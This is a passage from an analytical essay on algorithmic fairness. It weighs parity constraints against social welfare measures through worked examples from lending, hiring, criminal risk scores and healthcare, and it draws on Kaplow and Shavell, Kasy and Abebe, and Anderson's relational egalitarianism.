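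The mechanism depends partly on the constraint, which is a substitute for parity in the decisions themselves. Researchers use such substitutes because exact parity constraints are usually hard to optimise under, and Hu and Chen argue that their result applies to many of the substitutes.

Hu and Chen tested the method on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a prediction of high income as a benefit, such as access to credit, and compared women with men. The parity constraint made no difference when its tolerance, ε, was above about 0.175. As they lowered ε further, women generally got more favourable predictions and men got fewer. But neither trend was steady, and at some points a stricter constraint left both groups worse off. Hu and Chen suggest that someone who cares more about welfare than parity might prefer an ε of about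 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

So on this dataset, the constraint mostly did what its supporters would want. The test gives good reason not to assume the strictest constraint is the fairest, but it is not evidence that parity usually harms women. Hu and Chen's measure also counts every favourable decision as a benefit, which is wrong for a loan the borrower cannot repay.

### When maximising welfare produces parity

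A welfare function can also produce parity without any information about groups. Alpha fairness, a family of functions often used in engineering, ranks outcomes the same way as the power means described earlier. Its parameter is the degree of inequality aversion, not Heidari and colleagues' exponent α. According to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Chen, Hooker and Leben have shown that a suitable choice of this parameter can achieve a desired degree of parity across several groups at once.

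Chen and Hooker's earlier mortgage model shows how this could happen. In that model, an applicant's utility is the amount lent multiplied by the probability of repayment. Suppose a bank has 150 units of money to divide between two applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Inequality aversion | Loans | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 150 and 0 | 135 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 90 and 60 | 81 and 36 |
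| 1 (product) | 75 and 75 | 67.5 and 45 |
| 2 | 67 and 83 | 61 and 50 |
| infinite (minimum) | 60 and 90 | 54 and 54 |

With an inequality aversion of 1, both applicants get the same loan. Reducing someone's chance of repaying by a third reduces the product by a third however the bank divides the money, so it does not change which division is best. The same would be true with more applicants, so groups would also get equal loans on average. When inequality aversion is below 1, the applicant more likely to repay gets the larger loan, and when it is above 1, the applicant less likely to repay does. A designer who cares a great deal about the worst off will therefore overshoot parity in loans.

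This agreement is fragile. If both applicants already had 10 units of utility before borrowing, maximising the product would give them 78 and 72. In general, maximising alpha fairness leads to statistical parity or equalized odds only under certain conditions, and it often violates both. With three or more groups, a parameter that equalises two of them may not equalise the rest.

Chen and Hooker ran a small test on the German credit data, which has records of 1,000 people. An ordinary model approved 70 per cent of younger applicants and 82 per cent of older ones. Among applicants who were good risks, it approved 82 per cent of the younger and 91 per cent of the older. When the bank divided a fixed budget, maximising total utility gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested, while maximising the product of utilities distributed loans more fairly between the groups. The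 fairer distribution is almost automatic in this model, because maximising the product gives everyone the same amount, up to the sum they requested, and Chen and Hooker generated the requests at random.

Chen and Hooker's other method is a better test because it adds a welfare term to the classifier's training. With a small weight on welfare, the product and the minimum narrowed the gaps between the age groups, while the total and an inequality aversion of 0.5 reduced them only slightly. With a larger weight, all four functions narrowed the gaps, and accuracy fell only a little. These results come from five random splits of one dataset, with utilities that Chen and Hooker chose, but they fit with Heidari and colleagues' finding that a higher welfare floor narrowed the error-rate gaps between racial groups in the COMPAS data.

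### The Pareto argument

When the two approaches conflict, welfarists can appeal to a theorem. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove that any standard for judging policies that gives weight to something other than people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that is worse for everyone.

Suppose each applicant would be equally well off under either of two lending rules, but a regulator prefers the one with equal approval rates. Now suppose the other rule also gives every applicant a penny. Kaplow and Shavell assume continuity, which here means that a small enough amount of money cannot reverse the regulator's preference. If a penny is small enough, the regulator still prefers the rule with equal approval rates, even though every applicant would be better off under the other one.

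The harm can be much larger than a penny, as in the earlier example of two groups of borrowers. When the lender gives up perfect predictions for equal approval rates, the first group's total falls from 80 units to 60 and the second's from 50 to 30. Nobody gains, and the gap between the groups is still 30. If borrowers lost 3 units by defaulting instead of 2, the gap would widen to 40. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) calls it well known that equal selection rates can widen the gaps between groups, so it limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions take effect.

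Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang objected that Kaplow and Shavell's theorem covers only choices within a single society, whose members have fixed utility functions. Welfarism in social choice theory also requires a society to rank utilities in the same way whatever those functions are, and the theorem needs further assumptions to show that. In a reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, because even within one society the principles they criticise depend on more than utilities. For example, the principle that punishment should fit the crime can rank two legal systems differently even if everyone is equally well off under both. A requirement of equal approval rates also depends on more than utilities. But once we know who belongs to which group, a requirement that groups have equal average utility depends only on utilities,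 so the theorem does not cover it. It is still open to the levelling-down objection that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raise against parity in general.

A defender of parity can respond by giving up continuity. A regulator could first discard every rule that is Pareto-inferior to another available rule, and then use parity to choose among the rest. Hu and Chen's method would help, because it calculates both groups' welfare at every value of ε. But the regulator would then have to reject a rule that satisfies parity whenever another available rule made everyone better off, however slightly. Someone who considers unequal approval rates a serious injustice may find that unacceptable.

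The Pareto principle is also less decisive in cases like the hospital's. Replacing the coin toss with the welfare-maximising rule raises average utility from 0.5 to 0.8 in both groups. This is a Pareto improvement if we compare groups but not if we compare individuals, because 40 of the 200 patients are worse off. Someone who knew their group but not their state of health would welcome the change, while someone who already knew that they were ill and in group 0 would oppose it. The Pareto principle does not specify which of these points of view should count.

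### The defence of parity

One practical defence of parity is that nobody knows the true utilities, and the estimates may be biased. Suppose both mortgage applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying, but biased records make the second applicant's chance look like 0.6. With an inequality aversion of 0.5, the bank would lend them 90 and 60 when it should lend them 75 each. A rule requiring equal loans would correct the mistake even if nobody detected it. This defence would fail if the utilities were known, and it works better for statistical parity than for equalized odds, which depends on records of who is qualified that may also be biased.

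Parity is also easier to audit. To check statistical parity, an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and the decision. To check a claim about welfare, they need utilities, and a company could choose utilities that make its model look good. Equalized odds is harder to audit than statistical parity because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Parity's advantage would mostly disappear if both the company and the auditor knew the utilities.

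Even then, legal duties would remain. Anti-discrimination law covers how decisions treat protected groups, and a lender cannot usually answer a complaint by showing that average welfare went up. Liang and Lu say that a designer may adopt a parity constraint because of law, policy or public opinion. But a law can be binding and still be wrong about fairness. Chen and Hooker object that there is no clear principle for choosing which groups to protect, other than accepting the groups the law names. Parity can also conflict with the law, because a lender that equalises approval rates by using a different cut-off for each group may break a rule against treating people differently.

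If we knew everyone's utilities, the strongest remaining defence of parity rules would be that they track discrimination. Even Hu and Chen accept that a gap between groups is sometimes objectionable in itself, and that closing it can matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's welfare. A welfarist can account for part of this. If being refused because of one's race is humiliating or damages one's prospects, complete information about utilities would include those harms. But someone may object to such a refusal regardless of how much harm it does, and measuring utility cannot answer that objection.

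The objection supports a ban on discrimination more directly than it supports parity. A parity gap is evidence of discrimination, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else could explain the gap. In the hospital example, checking for equalized odds correctly identifies a rule that assigns treatment by group membership alone. But if the hospital had a perfect test, it would treat 80 people in one group and 20 in the other, which would violate statistical parity without any discrimination by the hospital.

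## Can the utilities be measured and compared?

To rank decision rules by welfare, a designer needs a number for how well off each rule would leave each person. The available numbers often come from biased records, ignore differences in need and describe only the moment of the decision. Better data can correct many of these faults, but data alone can't determine how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Every welfare score therefore depends partly on a judgement about that, and so does a decision to maximise accuracy instead.

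### Labels that record past unfairness

In Heidari and colleagues' measure, each person's benefit depends on their recorded label. If that label is not what the person deserves, the calculated benefit will be wrong too.

Suppose an employer has always underpaid women. Everyone on the staff deserves a salary of 0.6, but the men, who make up half the staff, earn 0.6 and the women earn 0.4. A model that predicts these past salaries perfectly gives everyone a benefit of 1 when benefit is measured against the recorded salaries, so it meets any welfare floor up to 1. Measured against the salaries they deserve, the women's benefit is only 0.8. With α = 0.5, the true average utility is 0.947, so a regulator who knew what the women deserved would find that the model fails a floor of 0.95.

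A wrong yes-or-no label does more damage. If a model wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend, that person's benefit is 0. If the police then arrest them for something they did not do, the prediction looks correct in the records, and the calculated benefit rises to 1.

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) warns that algorithms trained on police encounters will reproduce any police bias. Kasy also cites a healthcare algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need, although cost also depends on income and insurance. As a result, Black patients got lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

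Sometimes the designer can find a better label, such as a direct measure of illness. More generally, an analyst can define utility by how a decision changes someone's income or health, without deciding what that person deserves. This avoids the biased label, but the analyst then has to choose an outcome and find out how the decision affects it.

### The same utility function for everyone

Heidari and colleagues give everyone the same exponent α for simplicity. Letting it vary between people would not capture most differences in need. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the decision would have the same utility for a homeless applicant for housing as for someone who wants a second bathroom. To reflect the difference, a designer would have to change the benefits or give people different weights.

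Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass an exit exam if they got extra help. The model does not predict how much each student would gain from passing. The school could ask the students, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. If passing is worth 3 to one student and 2 to another, and there is only one place, the second student can get it by reporting 4.

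Economists often use money to avoid this problem. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) describe a standard measure, the amount of money that would leave someone as well off as the favourable decision. A rich student might want £1,000 instead of the extra help and a poor student only £200, because the poor student needs the money more. Kasy and Abebe therefore multiply each amount by a welfare weight. The school would help the poor student if a pound for them counted more than five times as much as a pound for the rich student. But choosing these weights is itself a comparison between the two students.

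A good argument for using the same utility function for everyone when nobody knows who needs more goes back to the economist Abba Lerner. Suppose two people share two units of benefit, and one of them gets twice as much utility as the other from the same benefit, but we don't know which. If their utilities are √b and 2√b, an equal split gives a total of 3, while giving 1.5 units to one at random and 0.5 to the other gives 2.90 on average. The argument no longer applies once the designer has evidence of who has the greater need, such as a record of disability.

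### What each welfare function has to compare

Suppose rule F gives two people utilities of 2 and 5, and rule G gives each of them 4. If utilities only describe each person's own choices, we can triple one person's utilities without changing what they would choose. The table shows how this affects three welfare functions, with F's score first.

| Utilities under F and G | Sum | Minimum | Product |
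|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 5) and (4, 4) | 7 < 8 | 2 < 4 | 10 < 16 |
| Second person's tripled: (2, 15) and (4, 12) | 17 > 16 | 2 < 4 | 30 < 48 |
| First person's tripled: (6, 5) and (12, 4) | 11 < 16 | 5 > 4 | 30 < 48 |
| 10 added to the first person's: (12, 5) and (14, 4) | 17 < 18 | 5 > 4 | 60 > 56 |

The economists Amartya Sen (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980), whom Heidari and colleagues cite for their axioms, studied which comparisons of utility different welfare functions require. A sum requires comparable units. Moving from G to F lowers the first person's utility by 2 and raises the second person's by 1, so we have to know whether both changes are measured in the same unit. We don't need to know who is better off, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises the totals for F and G equally.

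To use the minimum, by contrast, we have to know who is worse off, but not by how much. If we cube all four utilities, G still has the higher minimum, although F now has the higher sum, 133 to 128.

The product needs neither of these comparisons, which is also why Nash's bargaining solution does not depend on units. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person, as the last row shows. In bargaining, zero is what a person gets without a deal. For a loan applicant, zero could be the utility of being refused or of being destitute, and the choice can change which rule ranks first.

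Doing without comparisons between people is not a promising alternative. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen showed that the result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare utilities between people.

Heidari and colleagues' axiom about common scale covers only changes that multiply everyone's benefit by the same number. If the numbers in the example are benefits, their measure can still reverse its ranking when one person's scale changes, but a lower α requires a larger change. F overtakes G when the second person's scale grows by a factor of more than 2 with α = 1, about 6 with α = 0.5, and about 53,000 with α = 0.1. But a low α also means that small errors in benefits near zero have a large effect on utility. Raising a benefit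 from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to utility when α is 1, but 0.63 when α is 0.1.

For many decisions, a rough comparison of utilities is enough. Suppose rule G gives the first person two more units of utility than rule F and the second person one fewer. G then has the higher total as long as one unit for the second person is worth less than two units for the first. We may be confident of that without knowing the exact exchange rate. Sen called this partial comparability. It seems to me the best reply to the claim that nobody can compare utilities, because the designer can report the range of assumptions under which a rule remains best. If that range is narrow, the welfare score should not decide the choice of rule by itself.

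### After the decision

A loan that looks like a benefit when the bank approves it can still harm the borrower later. Lydia Liu and colleagues studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model in which repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

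A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan will lend only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying, so its borrowers' credit scores rise on average. A requirement of equal approval rates could make it lend to people in a disadvantaged group who have a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and their scores would fall by an average of 37.5 points. Liu and colleagues proved that common parity criteria can cause harm in cases where an unconstrained lender would not.

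The basic version of Heidari and colleagues' measure does worse here than a profit-seeking bank. For the applicant with a 50 per cent chance of repaying and α = 0.5, approval has an expected utility of 1.21 and refusal 0.5, because the measure assigns the highest benefit to an applicant who is approved and then defaults.

A designer can fix this by setting the benefit to 3 for a repaid loan, 2 for a refusal and 0 for a default, which makes refusal better for this applicant. But these benefits would measure how the loan turns out for the applicant, not how the decision compares with what the applicant deserves.

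In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention over many rounds, and found that looking only one step ahead gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. Rosenfeld and Xu add that a decision can change the outcome the model is predicting. A student's exam result may depend on whether the school offers help, so there is no single true label to predict. Measuring later welfare therefore requires evidence about how decisions affect outcomes.

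### Whose aims do fairness measures encode?

Kasy and Abebe distinguish between merit, which the decision maker cares about, and the outcome that matters to the decision subject. In hiring, these might be productivity and income. Many fairness criteria require only that people of equal merit be treated equally. One of these, predictive parity, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. If merit is binary and an employer can predict it perfectly, hiring everyone worth the wage automatically satisfies predictive parity.

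Kasy concludes that such criteria encode the decision maker's interests. In one of the paper's examples, a company's algorithm does not promote two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for older relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm is maximising profit as intended.

A theorem in the same paper supports this by showing that several fairness criteria are nearly satisfied if an employer's profit is close to what it could earn with perfect knowledge of merit. Suppose 1 per cent of hiring decisions are wrong and both kinds of error cost the same. If qualified people from each of two groups make up a quarter of all applicants, the hiring rates for qualified people in the two groups can differ by at most 8 percentage points. But if qualified people from one group make up only 1 per cent of applicants, the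 bound is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

I think this shows less than Kasy claims. Real employers cannot predict productivity perfectly, so the most profitable rule available to them may be far from fair by these criteria. As Kasy accepts, the theorem also does not cover statistical parity, which does not refer to merit.

Kasy and Abebe's positive proposal is stronger. They examine how an algorithm changes the distribution of outcomes within and between groups. In one example, two people in an advantaged group start with 1 unit of welfare each, and two people in a disadvantaged group start with 0. One person in each group is productive, and a job adds 1 unit.

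With a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people, the employer hires both of them and the productive advantaged person, which leaves the disadvantaged people with 1 each and the advantaged people with 1 and 2. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only the two productive people, which satisfies predictive parity but leaves the disadvantaged people with 0 and 1. The subsidy also creates a third job, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But even with only two jobs, giving both to the disadvantaged people would leave all four people with 1.

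Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS data to estimate how risk scores affect time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one. In the other, the scores predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Reoffended among those scored above 4 (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Gap in days |
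|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves down the table, while the gap in jail time between the groups nearly doubles from the first row to the second. The gap then shrinks slightly in the last row, although Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between the groups grows at each step. Inequality among all defendants does grow, since the range of jail time for the middle half widens from 24 to 25 and then 60 days. All these estimates assume that scores are effectively random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

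An audit of this kind needs similar people who got different decisions. If a lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, nobody can observe how those people would have fared with a loan. Kasy mentions this limit in a footnote, but it is important in practice because many algorithms use fixed cut-offs. The method also assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else, which is false when two people compete for the same job.

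Analysts must also choose whose outcomes to include. Decisions about jail time affect defendants, but they can also affect potential victims. Kasy treats this choice as a normative one that comes before any estimate, along with the choice of whether to measure people's resources, their opportunities or the satisfaction of their preferences.

Other researchers agree that outcomes deserve more attention. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) calls the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and people's real outcomes "nebulous" at best. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) makes reducing an existing disparity the objective, for example by choosing which career fairs a hiring committee should attend.

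### Inferring weights from an existing policy

If we can estimate how much people gain from a policy, we can work backwards to the weights it implies, much as Hu and Chen do for classifiers.

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start early, so Björkegren and colleagues could estimate how much different households gained. They then looked for the weights that best explained the programme's ranking of 7,767 households.

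Indigenous households ranked higher than otherwise similar households, but they also gained more, and the implied weight on their welfare was about 16 per cent lower (the paper gives 17.4 per cent, which is a difference in logarithms). Poorer, larger and less educated households had higher implied weights. A revised ranking from 2003 implied a slightly higher weight for indigenous households, close to what Mexican residents said they wanted in a 2023 survey.

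These results show that a group's priority can be a poor guide to the weight a policy gives its welfare. They are less reliable as evidence of the exact weights, because a decision depends only on the product of each person's weight and gain. If we doubled someone's measured gain and halved their weight, the new numbers would explain the decision equally well.

The choice of units also matters in the study by Björkegren and colleagues. Its main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 per cent increase counts equally for rich and poor households. When they counted each peso equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households rose above average. The conclusion that the programme undervalued these households therefore depends on an assumption about utility.

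The method also needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives it. Björkegren and colleagues use the ages and sexes of household members. If officials gave priority to households with elderly women because they considered them needier, the method could wrongly attribute that priority to an interest in the programme's effects. Officials also designed the ranking to identify poor households before anyone had measured those effects. Their beliefs about who would gain may have differed from the later measurements, so the implied weights need not match their intentions.

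Kasy and Abebe interpret the weights implied by decisions as a measure of power. In their model, a favourable decision makes sense if the person's weight multiplied by their gain exceeds the cost. If a loan costs 6 units, approving an applicant who would gain 2 implies a weight above 3, while refusing one who would gain 12 implies a weight below 0.5. On this reading, the first applicant has more social power than the second.

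### Learning from a sample

Even with an agreed measure of utility, a designer has data on only some of the people a model will affect. Cousins studies when a model that looks best in a sample will also be nearly best for the whole population. The approach uses each group's prediction loss rather than its utility, because machine learning has no neutral way to convert between them.

Cousins calls the combined harm malfare and measures it with a power mean of the groups' losses, using an exponent of at least 1 so that high losses get extra weight. Malfare can rank models differently from a welfare function. Suppose one model is wrong for 10 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, and a second model is wrong for 35 per cent of both. With an exponent of 2, malfare is 0.361 for the first model and 0.35 for the second, so the second is better. But if welfare is the product of the groups'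 accuracies, it is 0.45 for the first and 0.42 for the second, so the first is better.

Cousins proves that, for many kinds of model, a large enough sample makes it very likely that the chosen model's malfare is within a small margin of the lowest possible. The required sample size depends on the margin, the desired confidence, the number of groups and the type of model, but not on the choice of malfare function or the data's distribution.

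No such general guarantee is possible for welfare, because some welfare functions are too sensitive near zero. If two groups have estimated utilities of 1 and 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the second utility is really 0.01, the mean is 0.1, so a sampling error of 0.01 in one utility causes an error of 0.1 in welfare. By contrast, an error in a group's loss never changes malfare by more than the size of that error.

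This is a good reason to use malfare when prediction errors are what harm people, as when a speech recognition system misunderstands its users. It helps much less with lending. A very accurate model may correctly predict that someone will default, but its low loss doesn't measure how much a refusal harms that person.

### Accuracy also compares people

Rosenfeld and Xu argue that a designer who distrusts all these numbers and maximises accuracy instead is still maximising a welfare function. They treat accuracy as a scarce resource because a limited model cannot predict correctly for everyone, so its designer has to choose who gets the correct predictions.

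Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 5 units of welfare to ten patients and 1 unit to ninety others. A model that is right about all ninety and wrong about the ten is 90 per cent accurate and creates 90 units. A model that is right about the ten and about 75 of the others is 85 per cent accurate but creates 125 units. Someone who chooses the first model because the values are uncertain is still acting as if a diagnosis were worth about the same to everyone.

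This reply puts accuracy and welfare on an equal footing, but it doesn't make anyone's estimates of utility more reliable. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that a planner could choose the wrong welfare function, fail to optimise the right one or rely on false assumptions about behaviour. They also list the need to measure and compare utilities among the standard criticisms of welfare economics. They note that most current studies still combine real data with simulated behaviour, so there is little direct evidence of how well welfare-based systems work for the people who use them.

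## Does welfare leave out part of fairness?

Some critics would say that a welfare score misses part of fairness even if a designer could measure exactly how well off each decision would leave everyone and compare one person's gain with another's loss. Their objections concern people's social standing, the reasons for a decision, what applicants deserve and the society in which the algorithm operates. The objection about reasons is the hardest to answer, because a racist hiring rule can leave every applicant as well off as a lottery would. Several of the others apply only to particular ways of measuring utility.

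### Equality as a relationship

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should compensate people for bad luck they did not choose. Her article is about citizens and the state, not algorithms or social welfare functions.

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians have forgotten what egalitarian movements fought against. Caste, slavery and racial segregation ranked people as superior and inferior, and that ranking led to unequal shares of wealth and freedom. She considers two people equal when each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the other by principles the other can accept. This is relational equality, the view that equality concerns how people relate to one another, not only how goods are distributed.

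A transfer that makes someone better off can still violate relational equality. Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that sends money to untalented people with a letter saying that their abilities are too meagre to earn much. The recipients are richer, but the state has declared them inferior.

She also discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Tiny Tim would still be happy without his wheelchair, and the money it costs would console the sullen Scrooge. Suppose Tim and Scrooge have utilities of 9 and 3 if Tim keeps the wheelchair, and 8 and 5 if Scrooge gets the money. The second outcome has a higher average, product and minimum, and a smaller gap, so all four standards favour taking away the wheelchair. Anderson objects that private satisfaction cannot make up for a disadvantage that society imposes, such as exclusion from public places.

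Her alternative, democratic equality, guarantees every citizen lifelong access to what they need to stand as an equal. This includes food, medical care, education, a free choice of occupation, and the ability to vote and to appear in public without shame. The guarantee does not cover everything that affects welfare. A careless driver may suffer far more from the death of her son in a crash she caused than from an untreated leg injury. Anderson thinks society owes her surgery on her leg but no compensation for her grief, even if the grief leaves her below some threshold of welfare.

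Richard Arneson (1999), one of the luck egalitarians Anderson criticised, replied that well-being is not the same as contentment or getting what one wants. He measures it by how far a person achieves what is objectively worthwhile. If mobility is an important part of a good life, Tim loses much more than one unit of well-being when he loses his wheelchair, however cheerful he remains. The example is then an objection to measuring utility by satisfaction, and a welfarist can accept that objection.

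### Neglect and paternalism

Fish and Stark draw on Anderson's article to argue that welfare-based approaches neglect the social equality of workers and give the people who use these approaches paternalistic oversight of everyone else.

Anderson's example of neglect is a person, usually a woman, who gives up paid work to care for children or sick relatives. The strictest luck egalitarians regard her poverty as a result of her choice, so they think she has no claim to help. In an ordinary welfare function, the reason someone is badly off makes no difference, so under maximin a carer with a utility of 1 has the same priority as anyone else with a utility of 1.

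The charge is more convincing against Heidari and colleagues' benefit function, which compares the outcome people receive with the one they supposedly deserve. If a carer returning to work is recorded as deserving a salary of 0.2 and an executive 0.9, and a model predicts both figures exactly, the two count as equally well served.

Carers can also be missing from the data because they never applied. A firm could discourage them from applying and then report high average welfare among its applicants. Fish and Stark evaluate whole equilibria partly to stop decision makers from manipulating who takes part. A welfare measure could include people who did not apply, though a single employer would rarely know enough about them.

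Paternalism usually means restricting people's freedom for their own good. Anderson accepts seat-belt laws because the freedom they limit is trivial, but she objects when people are made to join a social insurance scheme because they supposedly cannot run their own lives. Fish and Stark use the word more broadly, to criticize decision makers for choosing which data to turn into labels, which attributes count as sensitive and who can avoid the algorithm altogether. This is a reasonable complaint about unaccountable power, but it applies equally to a bank that cares only about profit.

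A welfare approach can be paternalistic in the ordinary sense too. If defaulting harms borrowers, a lender who maximises their welfare may refuse someone who understands the risk and wants the loan anyway. Measuring utility by applicants' own preferences would avoid this, but people who expect bad treatment may learn to be satisfied with it. Anderson proposes guaranteeing certain goods because citizens owe them to one another, regardless of what would make each recipient happiest. That works for medical care and the vote, but it gives a lender much less guidance about a risky loan.

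### A test that also depends on payoffs

Fish and Stark's own test for blatant unfairness is open to the same charge of paternalism, because an auditor using it would have to decide what a job is worth to a candidate and how much is enough. Fish and Stark describe their approach as "largely consistent" with welfare-based ones, though it has a different motivation.

They can reply that nobody imposes these numbers from outside in their hiring game, because the firm and the candidate already accept each other's payoffs. But maximin would use the same agreed payoffs, so the reply supports maximin equally well. Their test does have one advantage over Heidari and colleagues' measure, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what the candidate deserves.

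Fish and Stark expect the two approaches to diverge in more complex settings, where people disagree about one another's payoffs or are unsure of their own goals. They leave this question open and offer no model of it. One possible case is a warehouse whose software assigns irregular shifts. The managers think each worker loses 1 unit of utility from this, while the workers say they lose 4. A welfarist would want to find the right number and might ask the workers in order to find it. A relational egalitarian would want the company to consult the workers and justify the schedule to them even if the managers' estimate were correct.

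So the approaches can differ even when the numbers are right and everyone agrees on the payoffs. Fish and Stark say that people who accept each other's payoffs can justify their actions only by those payoffs. But a rejected applicant could agree with a racist employer on exactly what the job was worth and still object to the reason for the rejection.

### Two hiring rules with the same utilities

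Suppose a firm has two jobs and four equally qualified applicants, two Black and two white. A job is worth 1 to each applicant, and a rejection is worth 0. Under one rule, a manager who considers Black people inferior hires the two white applicants. Under the other, the firm draws lots and the two white applicants happen to win, which had a one-in-six chance of happening.

| Applicants | Utility under the racist rule | Utility after the lottery | Expected utility before the lottery |
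|---|---|---|---|
| Two Black applicants | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Two white applicants | 1 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |

Any function of the final utilities gives the lottery and the racist rule the same score. A welfarist can reply that people's chances matter too. Before the draw, everyone has an expected utility of 0.5 under the lottery, while the Black applicants have an expected utility of 0 under the racist rule. The lottery therefore scores higher if maximin is applied to expected utilities. It also scores higher on the average of their square roots, with 0.71 against 0.5. The plain average is 0.5 under both rules.

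This answer no longer works if a second firm hires everyone the first one rejects, for an equally good job, and nobody ever learns why the first firm rejected them. Every applicant then has a utility of 1 under both rules, before and after the decision, so any welfare function must give the two rules the same score. The same is true of functions that give extra weight to groups, and of a threshold on each person's utility. Fish and Stark's test cannot distinguish the rules either, since it uses only payoffs. Anyone who thinks the racist rule is less fair must accept that fairness depends on something besides utilities.

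In a reply to critics, Anderson (1999) makes the same point about *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools, citing studies which found that segregation made Black children feel inferior and interfered with their learning. Anderson argues that segregation would have been wrong even if the children had borne the indignity unharmed, because the state would still have been branding them as inferior.

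Anderson holds that equality limits which considerations can count as reasons for an action, but does not forbid every use of race. She imagines a flu virus that gives Black children a mild cold but could kill white children. Separating the children by race until the epidemic ended would be acceptable, because the motive would be saving lives, not contempt. The same policy can therefore be fair or unfair depending on the reason for it.

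### How a welfarist can respond

One response is to count the insult as a loss of utility. Arneson takes this view of paternalism, treating insult and stigma as harms that a large enough benefit can outweigh. This response works for most real cases of discrimination. But in the modified hiring case nobody knows about the insult, so it causes no distress.

The welfarist could say that contempt is bad for its target even if they never find out, just as a secret betrayal might be. The utilities would then differ after all. However, the designer would have to decide that the treatment was wrongful before assigning the numbers, so the welfare score would depend on that judgement and could not explain it. The harm could also be outweighed. If the insult lowers the two rejected applicants' utilities by 0.1 each and the prejudiced manager gains 0.3 from excluding them, the racist rule has the higher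 total. Most people would want to exclude the manager's pleasure, but the score would then depend on the source of a utility as well as its size.

A better response treats non-discrimination as a rule that promotes welfare. Arneson says that when the relevant facts are unknown or hard to discover, we should adopt whatever norms best serve well-being, and he allows that Anderson's ideals might be fairly good means to that end. A strict ban on racist hiring is easy to defend this way, because employers who claim that their discrimination harms nobody are usually mistaken or lying, and an exception for harmless cases would invite abuse.

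This justifies the ban, but it does not show what is wrong with the harmless case itself. It also makes the ban depend on its effects, whereas Anderson thinks racist treatment is wrong whatever its effects. A welfarist can reply that our intuitions about harmless racism are unreliable because we learned them in a world where racism does enormous harm. That is a fair reason for caution about an artificial example, but many people do not change their minds after accepting that nobody in the example is worse off, which makes the reply less persuasive.

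Consequentialism is roughly the view that only outcomes matter. Dallas Card and Noah Smith use it in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) to criticise common definitions of algorithmic fairness. They accept that it is hard to apply, because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently and someone has to combine those values. But a consequentialist need not be a welfarist. They could count an act of discrimination as a bad outcome in itself, beyond its effect on anyone's utility, and would then agree with Anderson that utilities are not enough.

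Reasons are harder to identify when software makes the decision. The relevant reasons belong to the people who chose the model's objective, data and inputs, since the model itself has no contempt for anyone. If those people knew that it rejected Black applicants and did not care, Anderson's principle clearly applies. If the model learned the pattern from old records and nobody noticed, it is less clear that anyone acted on a bad reason, and the better objection may be that the model harmed the applicants.

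### Desert and claims

Suppose two applicants are equally well off, and a job would add 4 units to the qualified applicant's utility and 5 to the unqualified applicant's. If only the applicants' welfare matters, the unqualified applicant should get the job. Many people would find this unfair to the qualified applicant, who seems to have a stronger claim.

Welfare can often explain that claim once the calculation includes everyone affected. An unqualified nurse could injure patients, and their losses would far outweigh one extra unit for the nurse. Exam grades are harder to explain this way, because a higher grade benefits the student and one undeserved B may not noticeably harm anyone else. Yet a student who gets a C has a complaint only if the work deserved a higher grade. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the utilities only of people who are equally deserving. They use "desert"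 broadly to mean anything that justifies unequal treatment, including urgent need.

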